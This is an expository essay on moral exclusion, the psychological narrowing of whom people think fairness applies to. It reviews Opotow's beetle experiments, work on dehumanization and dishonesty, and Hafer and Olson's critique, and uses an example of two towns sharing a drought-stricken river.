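# How people narrow their scope of justice when interests conflict, and whether an artificial optimizer could do the same

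## What does it mean to put someone outside the scope of justice?

A person's scope of justice is the psychological boundary within which they think fairness applies. Most people feel bound to deal fairly with family, neighbours and fellow citizens, but many feel no such obligation toward an enemy, a foreigner they will never meet, or an insect. Social psychologists call it moral exclusion when someone sees a person or group as outside this boundary, so that harming them seems acceptable.

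The idea comes from the social psychology of justice, the study of when people judge outcomes and procedures to be fair. It took shape in the 1980s, when several researchers were trying to explain how people who follow the rules among themselves come to take part in slavery, persecution or genocide. Later work has applied it to less extreme cases, such as layoffs, affirmative action and the treatment of immigrants. *Justice seems not to be for all*, a review of the field by Lima-Nunes, Pereira and Correia, describes the boundary as widening or narrowing with circumstances. It lists conflict of interest, where one party's gain is, or is thought to be, the other's loss, among the circumstances that narrow it.

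### Three founders

Most researchers start from the definition in *Moral exclusion and injustice* (Opotow, 1990), social psychologist Susan Opotow's introduction to a journal issue on the subject. She wrote that moral exclusion occurs when people perceive individuals or groups as outside the boundary "in which moral values, rules, and considerations of fairness apply". People then regard those they exclude as nonentities, expendable or undeserving, and see harming or exploiting them as appropriate or even just.

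The terms "nonentity", "expendable" and "undeserving" do not mean the same thing. A nonentity's interests are never considered, while an expendable person's interests are considered but judged worth sacrificing. Calling someone undeserving is itself a judgment about justice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that justice does not apply to them at all. *Distinguishing Two Meanings of Moral Exclusion* (Olson, Cheung and colleagues, 2011) later reported experiments on this tension.

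Opotow meant the definition to be broad enough to cover everything from ordinary discrimination to genocide. This breadth lets researchers look for a common process behind events of very different scale, but it also creates a risk of circularity. If the only sign that people have excluded a group is that they harm it, then exclusion cannot explain the harm. To use exclusion as an explanation, researchers need a way to detect it that doesn't rely on the harm it is supposed to cause.

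Opotow credits the term to Ervin Staub, a Hungarian-born psychologist who fled Nazism and then communism and went on to study the origins of mass violence. In Staub's account, people come to commit such violence by degrees, as their own actions change them, including actions that seem trivial. Saying "Heil Hitler" harmed nobody by itself, but people who said it every day got into the habit of separating those who belonged from those who did not, and that habit could later make worse acts easier.

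In *Oppression and Conflict* (2002), Morton Deutsch, who studied conflict and cooperation, listed exclusion among five kinds of injustice. The others were unfair distribution, unfair procedure, unequal punishment and the imposition of a dominant group's culture as the norm. He defined exclusion in terms of who "is and is not entitled to fair outcomes and fair treatment". On this definition, exclusion comes before the other four. People can argue about whether to divide something by need, by merit or equally, but each of these rules requires them to have already decided who is entitled to a share. Deutsch called the people who are entitled one's moral community, and he noted that its size varies widely. Albert Schweitzer included all living creatures and some Buddhists include the whole of nature, but most people include less.

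Deutsch's best-known illustration is Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Lima-Nunes and colleagues report Deutsch's point that Eichmann was a good family man, in most respects a "moral man", who nonetheless became a mass murderer. Such a man may hold the usual moral rules but apply them to a smaller group of people.

This possibility is important in general, but Eichmann has turned out to be a poor example of it. The New World's *We need to reconsider the idea of the banality of evil* describes a thoroughly indoctrinated man who regretted only that he had been too weak to do more to annihilate the "racial enemy", and who tried in court to pass as a pacifist and a moral universalist. If that is right, he thought the killing was a duty, and his conscience did not simply stop at a boundary. When we reason back from atrocities, we can easily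 confuse a person to whom the victims do not matter with one who believes they ought to suffer. That is a reason to look at a more ordinary case.

### Exclusion, dislike and lesser weight

Suppose two towns take their water from the same river, and in a dry summer there is not enough for both. The upstream town controls the sluice.

Disliking people is different from putting them outside the scope of justice. In a town that controls the flow of water to another town downstream, a councillor may dislike the lower town because of old quarrels, a sporting rivalry or a belief that everyone there is rude. If she still insists on releasing the water it was promised, she has kept it within her scope of justice. The town's water engineer may bear the lower town no ill will, but if he sets the sluice by his own town's demand and it never occurs to him that anyone downstream has a claim, he has excluded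 them.

*The Scope of Justice for Muslim Americans* (Coryn and Borshuk, 2006) examined how 47 non-Muslim US citizens at a Midwestern university regarded a Muslim American family after the September 2001 attacks. Only about a third placed the family within their scope of justice. In open-ended answers, some participants wrote of threat and revenge, some showed only disconnection from the family and were ambivalent about whether justice applied to it, and others were concerned for its rights. A sample of 47 students can't show how common each attitude is in the population, but it does show that people can exclude others out of hatred or with hardly any feeling.

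Giving a group less weight is also different from putting it outside the scope of justice. Suppose the upper town gains *g* by taking some extra water, the lower town loses *l*, and the upper town's council multiplies its neighbours' losses by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The council takes the water when *g* is greater than *w* × *l*. With a weight of one half, a loss of 10 downstream still blocks any gain of 5 or less. That is partial, and perhaps unfair, but the lower town's losses still limit what the council will do. With a weight of zero, the council takes the water whenever it gains anything at all, and it doesn't need to know how much the lower town loses.

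Fairness involves more than the size of losses, so the arithmetic is incomplete. People who think they owe a neighbour justice also think they must keep their promises to the neighbour, listen to the neighbour's case, and give reasons for a refusal. The upper town could send tankers of drinking water downstream out of pity while denying that the lower town has any right to the river. It would then give some weight to the lower town's suffering but still leave the town outside the scope of justice. The aid would help the lower town, but the upper town could stop it without feeling that it had done wrong.

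Ofreneo and de Vela (2006), in *Political Violence as Moral Exclusion*, follow Opotow and Deutsch in taking morals to include norms, rights, entitlements, obligations and duties. On that reading, excluded people lose the standing to make a claim.

### Three attitudes that mark inclusion

Researchers in Opotow's tradition look at three attitudes to find out whether someone includes a given target in their scope of justice. Lima-Nunes and colleagues list them as the belief that fairness applies to the target, the willingness to give it a share of the community's resources, and the willingness to make sacrifices for its well-being. A resident of the upper town, for example, would be asked whether the lower town is owed fair treatment, whether it may have part of the water, and whether she would let her own garden die to keep the lower town's wells full.

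Each item is more demanding than the last. Agreeing that fairness applies to one's neighbours requires no sacrifice, so a person who agrees only to that has conceded very little, which is why the other two items are included.

During a conflict of interest, however, the items about sharing and sacrifice become hard to interpret. A resident may think that fairness applies fully to the lower town and conclude, by fair standards, that her own town has the better claim, because it is poorer or because the lower town wasted its reservoir. She will then refuse to share or to sacrifice, and two of her three answers will make her look like someone who has excluded her neighbours. Selfishness produces the same answers, because people often knowingly act unfairly. A drop in the willingness to share when water runs short is therefore weak evidence that the scope of justice has narrowed. A drop in the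 belief that fairness applies is much better evidence, because a shortage changes how much water there is to share but not what people owe their neighbours in principle.

A newer instrument takes a different approach. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, in *Moral Expansiveness* (2016), built a scale on which people sort 30 entities into four zones. The entities come from ten categories, from family and friends through out-groups, villains and animals to plants and the environment. An entity in the inner circle, whose welfare one has a moral obligation to ensure, scores 3; one in the outer circle, for which the sense of obligation is much weaker, scores 2; one on the fringes, which deserves minimal concern and to which one has no obligation, scores 1; and one outside the boundary scores 0. The sum measures how far a person's moral world extends. (Rocks and other objects were in an early version,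 but most participants struggled to think about the moral standing of a rock, and the researchers dropped them.)

Crimston and colleagues measured moral concern in degrees because it ranges from strong to none, and earlier measures had only asked people to circle what was in the moral circle or cross out what was not. Like Opotow, they believe inclusion should require some sacrifice. In their studies, people who scored higher were more willing to put humanitarian and environmental concerns ahead of self-interest, and volunteered more, even when the analysis controlled for established measures such as empathy and moral identity.

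The scale is limited for studying conflict because it was designed to describe a person, whereas the three attitudes describe a person's stance toward one target. Someone who puts all 30 entities on the fringes scores 30, and so does someone who puts ten in the inner circle and the other twenty outside, though the two would treat a rival town very differently. If a water dispute pushed one neighbour from the inner circle to the outside, the total would fall by only 3 points out of a possible 90.

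Grades of concern raise a difficulty for the definition. If concern fades by steps, there may be no line at which a group drops out, and "outside" may only mean the lowest level of concern. Groups at the fringes are hard to classify because people grant them some standing but feel no obligation to them. It seems best to say that concern comes in degrees, while the belief that one owes somebody fairness is less obviously a matter of degree, although people can be unsure whether they hold it.

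### From a conflict of interest to harm

Opotow called for research to predict how exclusion progresses. Lima-Nunes and colleagues report that in Opotow's later studies, more severe conflict was associated with more exclusion. A plausible path leads from a conflict of interest to sorting people into groups, then to moral justification, unjust procedures, and finally harm.

In the river case, the conflict comes from a dry summer. While the conflict is mild, residents may think of the other users as a cousin, a customer and the man who repairs tractors. As it sharpens, they begin to talk about "the lower town", and thinking of these people as a category makes it easier to deny them water. Next they give reasons, saying that the lower town is wasteful, has always taken more than its share and would do the same to them. On these grounds, the council meets without inviting delegates from downstream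 and sets the quota from figures it does not publish, and the wells downstream run dry. Council members regard such a meeting as prudent, though they would find it scandalous if it concerned a street in their own town.

Ofreneo and de Vela distinguish direct violence, in which one can point to the person who did the harm, from structural violence, which social arrangements produce continuously and for which no particular person seems responsible. Nobody in this story strikes anybody, and the harm done through the sluice timetable is structural. Such harm looks like the way things are run, so people rarely judge it immoral, and the last step of the sequence may happen without anyone upstream noticing.

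Deutsch describes how the Serbs, Muslims and Croats of Bosnia had more or less formed one moral community before Yugoslavia broke up, and treated one another with some civility. Then civil strife began, which he says power-hungry politicians started, and vilifying other ethnic groups became a political tool. Exclusion followed, and then the killing. The order is much the same as on the river, but here leaders also supplied ready-made group categories and justifications, because they stood to gain from them. Deutsch adds that societies under stress, such as from economic depression or war, often turn their frustration on some of their own members and deny them the treatment that others in the community normally expect.

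Histories told after the event tend to follow the order the teller already has in mind, though, and other researchers have proposed a different order. *Making a virtue of evil* (Reicher, Haslam and Rath, 2008) sets out five steps by which people come to celebrate inhumane acts as right: they construct an "us", define certain others as outside it, represent those others as a danger to the group's identity, champion their own group as uniquely good, and finally embrace eradicating the others as a defence of virtue. If this order is right, and exclusion comes before threat, conflict makes targets of people already left out more than it pushes anyone out. If conflict comes first, a group can be fully included until its interests collide with one's own. A mediator between towns competing for water in a drought might then do most good by finding more water, whereas if exclusion comes first, the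 mediator would have to work on how the towns define themselves long before any drought.

### Degrading a group, with or without a quarrel

Daniel Bar-Tal, an Israeli political psychologist, studied the same subject through language and labels. He used the term delegitimization for placing a group in an extremely negative category outside accepted norms. Webber (2014) explains in *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing* that Bar-Tal considered dehumanization one form of delegitimization. To dehumanize people is to deny them human qualities. This can mean denying what sets humans apart from other species, which likens people to animals, or denying human nature itself, which likens them to objects or machines. War propaganda mostly uses the animal form. Feminist writers have concentrated on the object form, in which men treat women as things to own and use.

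In an early experiment by Albert Bandura and two colleagues, published in 1975 and described by Webber, participants believed they were testing how electric shocks affect decision making. Before they began, a microphone seemingly left on by accident let them overhear the researchers describing the people they were about to punish, either as perceptive and understanding, as "an animalistic, rotten bunch", or in neutral terms. Participants punished the group more severely after hearing the degrading description, especially when several people shared responsibility for the punishment. But "animalistic" denies humanity while "rotten" condemns character, so we can't tell from the experiment which insult led to the harsher punishment.

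Likening people to animals also excludes them from the scope of justice only if animals are outside it too. The usual explanation is that killing a person is wrong but killing an animal generally is not, so someone reduced to an animal loses that protection. Schweitzer would reject the premise about animals. Dehumanization is therefore one route to moral exclusion, but it is not necessary, since the engineer at the sluice never thought his neighbours less than human, and it does not lead everyone to exclude the people they dehumanize.

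Bar-Tal proposed two models of why groups delegitimize others. In the ethnocentric model, people degrade another group to make their own look better, even when the two groups have no conflict. Research on infrahumanization, the tendency to see one's own group as more fully human, fits this model well. People readily credit outsiders with joy, surprise, fear and anger, which other animals also feel, but tend to reserve love, hope and contempt for their own group. Those who identify most strongly with their group do this most.

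In the conflict model, the process starts when one group blocks another's goal. Members of the blocked group come to see the other group as a threat and place it in a category that ordinary norms don't protect. They can then harm it with a clear conscience. People can use the same labels before a fight to prepare for it, or afterwards to excuse it.

The conflict model is the one about what happens when interests collide. It would be supported by a change in how people regard a group when nothing about the group has changed except what it stands to take from them. Contempt observed in the middle of a dispute does not establish the model, because the contempt may be older than the dispute. The upper town may have despised the lower town for generations, and the drought may only have given people an occasion to say so.

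## Does the scope of justice shrink when interests collide?

A fair test of the conflict model needs a target that people have no existing feelings about. In *Animals and the scope of justice* (1993), Susan Opotow had 363 high school students read different versions of a textbook article about a species of beetle. Few teenagers already have feelings about a particular beetle species, so if the groups came to regard it differently, the most likely reason was the version they had read.

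### The beetle experiment

Some students read that the beetle was similar to people, and others that it was dissimilar. Some read that it pollinated plants and acted as a natural insecticide, with benefits of $1 billion a year, and others that it killed crops and ate stored grain, at a cost of $1 billion a year. Every student then read two scenarios in which people's interests clashed with the beetle's. People's need for the beetle's habitat was questionable in the low-conflict scenario and serious in the high-conflict one.

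The students' scope of justice depended on both the beetle's usefulness and the severity of the conflict. It was wider for the useful beetle than for the harmful one, and students who had read about the harmful beetle were less willing to protect it. It was also narrower when the conflict was severe. According to Lima-Nunes and colleagues, students included the beetle only when the conflict was mild. The beetle was the same in the mild and severe scenarios, which differed only in the strength of people's claim on its home. Bar-Tal's conflict model would predict this narrowing. Opotow produced it deliberately, whereas historians of war and persecution can only observe it after the fact.

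The result for usefulness also concerns conflict, because a beetle that eats stored grain gains at the farmer's expense. Opotow therefore varied conflict in two ways, through whether the beetle was beneficial or harmful to people and through a dispute over land. But no student read about a beetle that made no difference to people, so we can't tell whether usefulness widened the scope of justice, harmfulness narrowed it, or both.

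The effect of severity also has more than one explanation. A student may conclude that people who seriously need the land should have it, regardless of what she thinks she owes to beetles, just as the resident of the upper town refuses to share water on grounds she considers fair.

Each student also read the low-conflict scenario before the high-conflict one, so an effect of order could look like an effect of conflict. By the second scenario, students had already rated the beetle and could see that only the human need had changed. Some may have guessed that the researcher expected a different answer, and others may have lost interest in the beetle. Opotow could have separated these influences from conflict by having half the students read the high-conflict scenario first.

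The fixed order can't account for the effect of usefulness, because students who read about the useful beetle read the scenarios in the same order as those who read about the harmful one. But it may have exaggerated the effect of severity, and we can't tell by how much.

### Why a similar rival might fare worse

The effect of similarity depended on how severe the conflict was. Students who saw the beetle as similar to people were more likely to believe that fairness could apply to it when the conflict was mild, but similarity narrowed the scope of justice when the conflict was severe.

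The order of the ratings is a poor explanation for this reversal. If students gave lower ratings the second time only because they were tired or had guessed the study's purpose, their ratings of similar and dissimilar beetles should have fallen together. If they had begun to forget the article, the difference between the two beetles should have shrunk toward zero, not changed direction.

The reversal is odd because people generally care more about animals' welfare when they see animals as more like humans, according to Bastian and Loughnan (2012) in *When closing the human animal divide expands Moral concern*. They cite Opotow's experiment in support, although only its low-conflict half fits. They also argue that the effect depends on how people frame the comparison, so a reminder of similarity does not always widen concern.

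One explanation for the reversal is that similar creatures tend to need similar things. Two towns that grow the same crops along a river need its water in the same weeks, while a town of potters might hardly notice the dry season. On this account, similarity does no harm until the resource runs short, when the most similar party becomes the closest competitor. Opotow's result fits this explanation if the students took "similar" to mean having similar needs.

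People may also credit a similar creature with more ability, and so think it can look after itself or is to blame for its troubles. Riley (2021) tested a similar idea in two online survey experiments, one about sea turtles harmed by plastic pollution and one about pigs harmed by people eating them. Describing the turtles as having free will strengthened people's belief that turtles have it. Riley also found evidence that political conservatives used this belief to excuse the harm, reasoning that a turtle with free will is partly responsible for what happens to it. The turtle experiment involved no contest over a resource, so it supports only the part of the explanation about blame.

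A third possibility is that people find it more uncomfortable to harm something like themselves, so they need a stronger reason to do it and find one by placing the creature outside their scope of justice. Studies of meat eating have examined this sort of motive at length. Such discomfort would explain why students worked harder to exclude the similar beetle, but not why they excluded it more than the dissimilar one, since they should have stopped once they had excluded both equally.

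### The results that went against prediction

Opotow's next beetle study helps decide between these explanations because it separated several things that "similar" can mean. In *Predicting Protection*, Opotow (1994) asked 432 high school students to allocate a resource to a beetle and to rate attitudes that marked out their scope of justice. She expected that seeing the beetle as similar to people, useful to them, or in need would affect whether students included it in their scope of justice, which would in turn affect whether they protected it.

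She tested this with mediation analysis, a regression method that splits an association into indirect and direct parts. Suppose each extra point of perceived neediness goes with *a* extra points of inclusion, and each extra point of inclusion goes with *b* extra points of protection among students who see the beetle as equally needy. Then each extra point of neediness goes with *a* × *b* extra points of protection by way of the scope of justice, and any remaining association is direct. Since both links come from students' own ratings and choices, the method can show that the data fit the proposed order of events, but not that the events happened in that order.

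As she had predicted, students who thought the beetle needier included it more in their scope of justice and, through that, protected it more. Her measure of similarity, however, split into two aspects, complexity and intelligence. Students who thought the beetle complex were more likely to include it but no more likely to protect it. Those who thought it intelligent were more likely to exclude it and were less protective, the opposite of what she had expected.

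The result for intelligence favours the explanation based on ability, since an intelligent beetle may seem better able to find another home, or a more formidable rival for this one. The result also counts against any simple rule that people extend justice to whatever resembles them, because intelligence is among the qualities people most readily think of as human. But the finding is still a correlation among teenagers thinking about an insect, and students who already cared little about beetles might have had other reasons for calling one clever.

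Usefulness also did not work as predicted. It strongly and directly influenced protection, so students protected a useful beetle for some reason other than its inclusion in their scope of justice. In the same way, an upstream town might keep the river flowing because a factory in the lower town buys its grain. That protects the lower town as long as the factory stays open, even if no one upstream thinks the lower town has a right to water.

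In the 1993 experiment, usefulness changed the scope of justice itself. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the earlier measure partly captured willingness to protect, which usefulness increases on its own. If so, the 1993 experiment probably overstates how much usefulness changes what people think they owe. The result for complexity, by contrast, implies that students can agree that fairness applies to a creature without doing anything more for it.

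A beetle is also an unusual test case. Most people already doubt that they owe an insect fairness, so a modest conflict of interest may be enough to make them exclude it. They are much surer that they owe fairness to their neighbours, and the same conflict might not change their minds.

### From insects to people

Coryn and Borshuk, Lima-Nunes and colleagues, and recent researchers on lying and cheating all studied human targets. None of them put the same target in a mild conflict for some participants and a severe one for others, so their work addresses the question less directly than the beetle experiment does, although its targets matter more.

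Without that comparison, another explanation is possible, which is that people extend less justice to those with whom they have weak ties, whether or not there is a conflict. Huo (2002) bases this argument on the idea that group members share an implicit contract about what they owe one another. Where the bond is weak, as with outsiders or someone leaving the group, people expect less justice. Joel Brockner's research on layoffs, which Lima-Nunes and colleagues describe, fits this view. Employees who kept their jobs cared less about whether the procedure had been fair when the company laid off people they were not close to. A layoff can be a conflict of interest, since one person's dismissal may save another's job, but Brockner compared degrees of closeness.

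Coryn and Borshuk studied a real and recent conflict by asking 47 students, after the September 2001 attacks, whether principles of fairness, restitution and corrective intervention applied to a Muslim American family. One third of the students included the family. The study has no figure from before the attacks, so the students may have been just as likely to exclude the family in 2000.

The reasons the students gave are more informative than the proportion. Those who excluded the family tended to justify it by pointing to international conflict, including the attacks. The family had not attacked anyone and was not competing with the students for anything. If the conflict did narrow the students' scope of justice, it did so by leading them to hold the family responsible for what strangers of the same religion had done. In this way, a conflict can lead people to deny fairness to others who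 have no part in it.

Lima-Nunes and colleagues (2013) instead studied how people get from prejudice against immigrants to discrimination when society disapproves of both. They used established scales to measure prejudice and belief in a just world (the belief that people get what they deserve), and wrote new scales for exclusion from the scope of justice and for discrimination. The discrimination scale included support for making immigrants pay more than citizens for social security. Participants used exclusion to justify their prejudice and discrimination, in effect holding that the nation's principles of justice did not cover immigrants' concerns. The pattern was stronger among those who believed that immigrants got what they deserved.

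They then ran an experiment in which they primed participants with the thought that the world is just and varied whether participants saw their own group's scope of justice as narrow. Those who saw it as narrow gave more support to discriminatory policies. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that exclusion can increase discrimination. But participants who learned that their fellow citizens had a narrow scope of justice also learned that discriminating would meet little disapproval, and that alone might have increased their support. The researchers' summary gives the direction of these results without sample sizes or effect sizes, and it lists the underlying paper as a manuscript under review.

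The researchers did not vary conflict in either part of this work. In their model, prejudice came first and exclusion served to excuse it. That is closer to the ethnocentric model, in which people degrade outsiders even without a conflict, than to the idea that the scope of justice changes when interests collide.

### Cheating allies and opponents

Attitude scales record what people are willing to tell a researcher. Economists and psychologists have begun to look instead at whom people will cheat for money when nobody can catch them. *Essays in Moral Decisions* (Martuza, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the Norwegian School of Economics, includes a preregistered experiment of this kind. Martuza and his co-authors expected people to cheat political opponents more than allies.

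The 1,177 participants were Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each learned whether their partner voted for their own party or the other one, and saw that party's donkey or elephant. They then silently guessed whether a die would land on an odd or an even number, watched the virtual roll, and reported whether they had guessed right. Participants who reported a correct guess received a $0.75 bonus, which doubled their payment for taking part. If they reported a wrong guess, the bonus went to their partner. Nobody else could know whether a given report was true.

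The researchers could still estimate how common lying was. Half the guesses should be right by chance. If a share *d* of the people who guessed wrong lie about it, the share reporting a correct guess will be *R* = ½ + *d*/2, so *d* = 2*R* − 1. Among participants paired with an ally, 458 of 622 reported a correct guess, so *d* was about 47%. Among those paired with an opponent, 400 of 555 did, so *d* was about 44%. This small difference was in the opposite direction from the prediction and well within chance (p = .460).

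A non-significant difference doesn't prove there is no difference, so Martuza also ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a difference of five percentage points. He concluded that they ruled out opponents being cheated five points more often than allies, but not the reverse. But his calculation treats the number of wrong guessers as known exactly, when it is subject to chance. Allowing for that gives a 90% interval from about 5 points more cheating of opponents to about 12 points more cheating of allies, so the evidence for equivalence from this experiment alone is borderline.

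Martuza, Sjåstad and colleagues (2025) report the same result from a further experiment with 2,341 participants in *Intergroup Bias in Selfish and Other Benefitting Dishonesty*. This makes a large bias against opponents less likely. The work had not been peer reviewed by August 2025, when Kragh (2025) reported in *We lie for those who are like us* that the researchers were preparing to submit it to a journal.

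Participants did think worse of their political opponents, but they cheated them no more than they cheated allies. When asked how many people in their partner's party would lie in the game, they overestimated by about 10 points for opponents and 1 point for allies. Most of that gap came from Democrats judging Republicans.

Group loyalty did affect lying when the liar had nothing to gain. In another experiment, with 1,710 participants, a false report earned money for someone else, and people lied 9 percentage points more often for an ally than for an opponent. On average, they did not lie to reduce an opponent's earnings. The researchers found that people would bend the rules for their own side, but found no sign that opponents had lost the protection of those rules.

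This leaves open whether conflict narrows the scope of justice. In the selfish version of the game, one player's gain was the other's loss whatever the partner's party, so the experimenters varied the party but not the conflict. The prospect of money may have led many participants to disregard allies and opponents alike. Or they may have considered lying unfair to both and done it anyway, in which case their scope of justice had not changed. The game can't distinguish these explanations because it records only whether participants lied.

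A $0.75 bonus also creates a much weaker conflict than a war or a drought. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (2025) studied groups in real conflicts of varying intensity and separated helpfulness between individuals from parochialism, the tendency to favour one's own group over others. Parochialism differed from one outgroup to another, which the researchers had not expected. According to the Max Planck Society's *How group loyalty and helpfulness determine our conflict behavior* (2025), people's attitude to another group depends on how threatening they perceive it to be. Researchers can't assign people to a real conflict, so this is an association, and groups in a bitter conflict usually also have a long history that could have shaped their attitudes.

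### Who gets more protection, and why

Cheating does depend on the victim in other ways. In eight experiments with 5,670 participants, Martuza and his co-authors found that people were more willing to cheat a big business than a small one, by about 0.31 standard deviations. In three experiments with real payments, an estimated 39% of decisions were dishonest when the business was big and 29% when it was small. Participants saw small firms as more vulnerable and more moral. Vulnerability is similar to the neediness that led Opotow's students to include the beetle in their scope of justice.

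One of these experiments included a neutral comparison, which the beetle experiment lacked. The researchers asked 1,178 people to imagine that a self-service checkout had charged them $1.89 for an item usually priced at $18.90, and asked whether they would tell the store. At a big store, 69% said they would leave without reporting the error, compared with 48% at a small store. The figure was 64% for a medium-sized store and 65% for a store of unstated size, neither reliably different from the big store. So people gave the small store extra consideration rather than treating the big one worse. Comparing only the big and small stores could not have distinguished between these two explanations, and Opotow's comparison of useful and harmful beetles has the same limitation.

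Deception also varies with what people know about the other person's conduct. In *People are less likely to selfishly deceive those who achieved status through virtue* (Boukarras, Placidi and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study, 151 participants played an online card game against six invented opponents. The opponent picked one of two face-down cards without seeing the result, and the participant reported whether it had won. Participants could take the reward by lying about a winning card. One randomly chosen player would receive money in proportion to the points they had won.

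Each participant read descriptions of opponents who had held high, middle or low status in an earlier group task. In one version of the study, status came from dominance: the opponent interrupted others and imposed their will. In the others, it came from competence or from virtue, such as helping others at a cost to oneself. The researchers varied status by changing how often the opponent showed the relevant behaviour, so the low-status opponent in the virtue version never helped anyone.

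Participants lied for their own gain far less often to a virtuous high-status opponent than to a dominant one. The gap was 4.09 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.78, so the odds of a lie were roughly 60 times as high for the dominant opponent (odds ratios this large overstate the difference in percentages). Participants also lied less to the virtuous high-status opponent than to the competent one. Against the researchers' prediction, they did not lie less to a competent high-status opponent than to a dominant one, and in the competence version of the experiment the opponent's status made no difference.

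Boukarras and colleagues drew on moral exclusion theory, which suggests that people are more likely to treat fairly those who are useful to them. They conclude that status alone may not keep someone inside the scope of justice. The game is a weak test of usefulness because, as the researchers point out, the competent opponent's skills were of no use to the player. The billion-dollar beetle, by contrast, benefited people like the students who read about it.

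Every version of the game had the same conflict of interest, but the opponent's past behavior differed. Participants lied more to high-status than to low-status people in the dominance version and did the reverse in the virtue version, so in both they lied most to whoever had treated the group worst. They also lied more to opponents who made them angrier and less to those they admired or respected more. The researchers suggest that anger may have made participants want to punish the dominant opponents, but they did not test this directly, nor did they ask whether participants thought that fairness applied to their opponents. A player who lies to punish a bully is applying a rule about what bullies deserve, so the lie does not by itself show that the player has excluded the bully from the scope of justice. Carolyn Hafer and James Olson have argued that much of the evidence for moral exclusion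 is ambiguous in the same way.

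## Are the excluded outside justice, or judged to deserve harm?

In *An Analysis of Empirical Research on the Scope of Justice* (2003), Hafer and Olson reviewed studies that assumed a circumstance such as a conflict leads people to exclude a target from their scope of justice, and that this exclusion leads them to treat the target badly. Hafer and Olson objected that researchers had often not measured the exclusion, but had changed the circumstance, recorded the worse treatment and inferred that exclusion had occurred. Where researchers had measured exclusion, their measures often picked up other things as well, and rival explanations fitted the results equally well.

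The main rival explanation is deservingness, the judgment that someone has earned the treatment they get. Opotow's work on affirmative action shows how easily the two explanations can be confused. Lima-Nunes and colleagues report her argument that people find affirmative action harder to accept when they believe a group does not deserve the benefits. But people who believe this are already applying a standard of justice to the group. The same is true of calling a group "undeserving", as Opotow's definition does.

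People can refuse someone basic courtesy because they think it is fair to do so. Many researchers treat respect as part of a fair procedure, so disrespect looks like a sign that someone has stopped applying fairness. But Lima-Nunes and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Larry Heuer and three co-authors, which found that respectful treatment may not seem fair to people who think the recipient doesn't deserve it.

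### The colleagues who lost their jobs

Brockner's 1990 layoff study illustrates the problem. The remaining employees showed little concern about layoffs of people they were not close to, and researchers have usually taken this as evidence that those colleagues were outside the employees' scope of justice.

Suppose an accountant hears that his company has dismissed twenty warehouse workers without notice or a hearing. It may never occur to him to ask whether this was fair, because he doesn't think he owes anyone in the warehouse anything. Or he may decide it was fair, assuming that managers had their reasons and chose the least productive workers. That is easier to assume about strangers, since he knows nothing that would contradict it. He might also think the dismissals were unfair but not mind very much. In all three cases, he would tell a researcher that he was not very concerned.

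He has put the warehouse workers outside his scope of justice only in the first case. In the second he has applied justice to them, perhaps lazily, and in the third he has given them less weight. Asking him whether the layoffs were fair would help, but a man who had never considered the matter might well answer "I suppose so". Telling him that the dismissed workers had the best record in the company would be more informative. This should trouble him if he had assumed that they deserved to go, but make little difference if he thinks that fairness to them is none of his business.

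### One term for two states of mind

Olson, Hafer and three colleagues argued in *Distinguishing Two Meanings of Moral Exclusion* that researchers had been using "moral exclusion" for two different things. The first, exclusion from moral principles, is the belief that principles such as justice don't apply to the target. The second, principled harm-doing, is denying a target the good treatment others receive, in the belief that this is morally right, although outside observers disagree.

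An engineer and a councillor can both leave the lower town's wells dry for different reasons. The engineer who sets the sluice without considering the town has excluded it from his principles. The councillor is doing principled harm if she votes to cut off the town's water because it wasted its reservoir, and would accept the same penalty for her own town.

The definition of principled harm-doing depends partly on the observer. A judge who sends a burglar to prison also withholds something other people enjoy and believes this is right, but few of us would call it moral exclusion, because most of us agree with the judge. If we came to think prison was barbaric, we might start to call it exclusion even though the judge's thinking hadn't changed. A researcher who uses the term in this sense is therefore both describing what the harm-doer believes and disagreeing with it.

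Lima-Nunes and colleagues place Brockner's work and some of Opotow's under exclusion from principles, and Bar-Tal's, Staub's and their own research on immigrants under principled harm. Their own research is hard to classify. The idea that the nation's principles of justice don't cover immigrants sounds like exclusion from principles, but their participants used it to justify discriminating, and people who feel a need to justify how they treat immigrants haven't entirely stopped thinking about justice.

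In two experiments, Olson, Hafer and their colleagues found evidence compatible with each meaning. They also found preliminary evidence that some of the circumstances thought to cause exclusion tend to produce exclusion from principles, while others tend to produce principled harm. Two experiments can't settle which circumstances have which effect, but the results suggest that both states of mind exist, so neither account can simply replace the other.

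Olson, Cheung and colleagues (2010) had earlier compared two explanations for why people help or harm a target, in *Deservingness, the scope of justice, and actions toward others*. People may act on what they judge the target deserves, or on whether they place it inside or outside their scope of justice. The researchers varied how useful the target was, how much it was in conflict with the participant, and how similar the two were, which are the circumstances Opotow had studied with her beetles. In their first two studies, they found some support for deservingness and none for the scope of justice. They designed a third to test whether exclusion might occur only in relatively extreme conditions.

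This counts against the usual reading of the beetle experiments. If the same three circumstances change how people treat a target by changing what they think it deserves, then a conflict of interest may change those judgments without changing which targets people include in their scope of justice. But comparing the two mediators can be misleading. "This target deserves help" is very close in meaning to "I ought to help this target", so a rating of deservingness may predict help partly because it nearly restates it. The belief that fairness applies to someone is less closely tied to any particular decision, since a person can hold it and still refuse to help.

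### Violence that seems right to those who commit it

The distinction matters most for serious harm. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) separates two motives for violence. In instrumental violence, people harm a victim to get something else, without particularly wanting the victim to suffer. In moral violence, they harm the victim because they believe the victim deserves it.

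Rai and colleagues reasoned that dehumanization should make it easier to harm people for some other gain, but not to harm them because they seem to deserve it. To deserve punishment, a person must be able to form intentions and understand why they are being punished. The researchers therefore defined dehumanization narrowly, as denying that someone has a mind that can plan, feel pain, and have emotions such as love and hatred.

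In their first experiment, with 187 participants, some people rated their approval of sweatshop goods and animal experiments, and others rated their approval of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers. Participants who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of using them (*r* = −0.39), but there was no such relation among those asked about murderers and soldiers (*r* = −0.01). Because these practices differ in many other ways, the second experiment, with 101 participants, asked only about military drone strikes. When asked about strikes that would kill Iraqi civilians as collateral damage, people who saw the civilians as less human approved more of the strikes (*r* = −0.34). When asked about strikes on ISIS terrorists, how human people thought the terrorists were did not reliably predict approval (*r* = 0.11).

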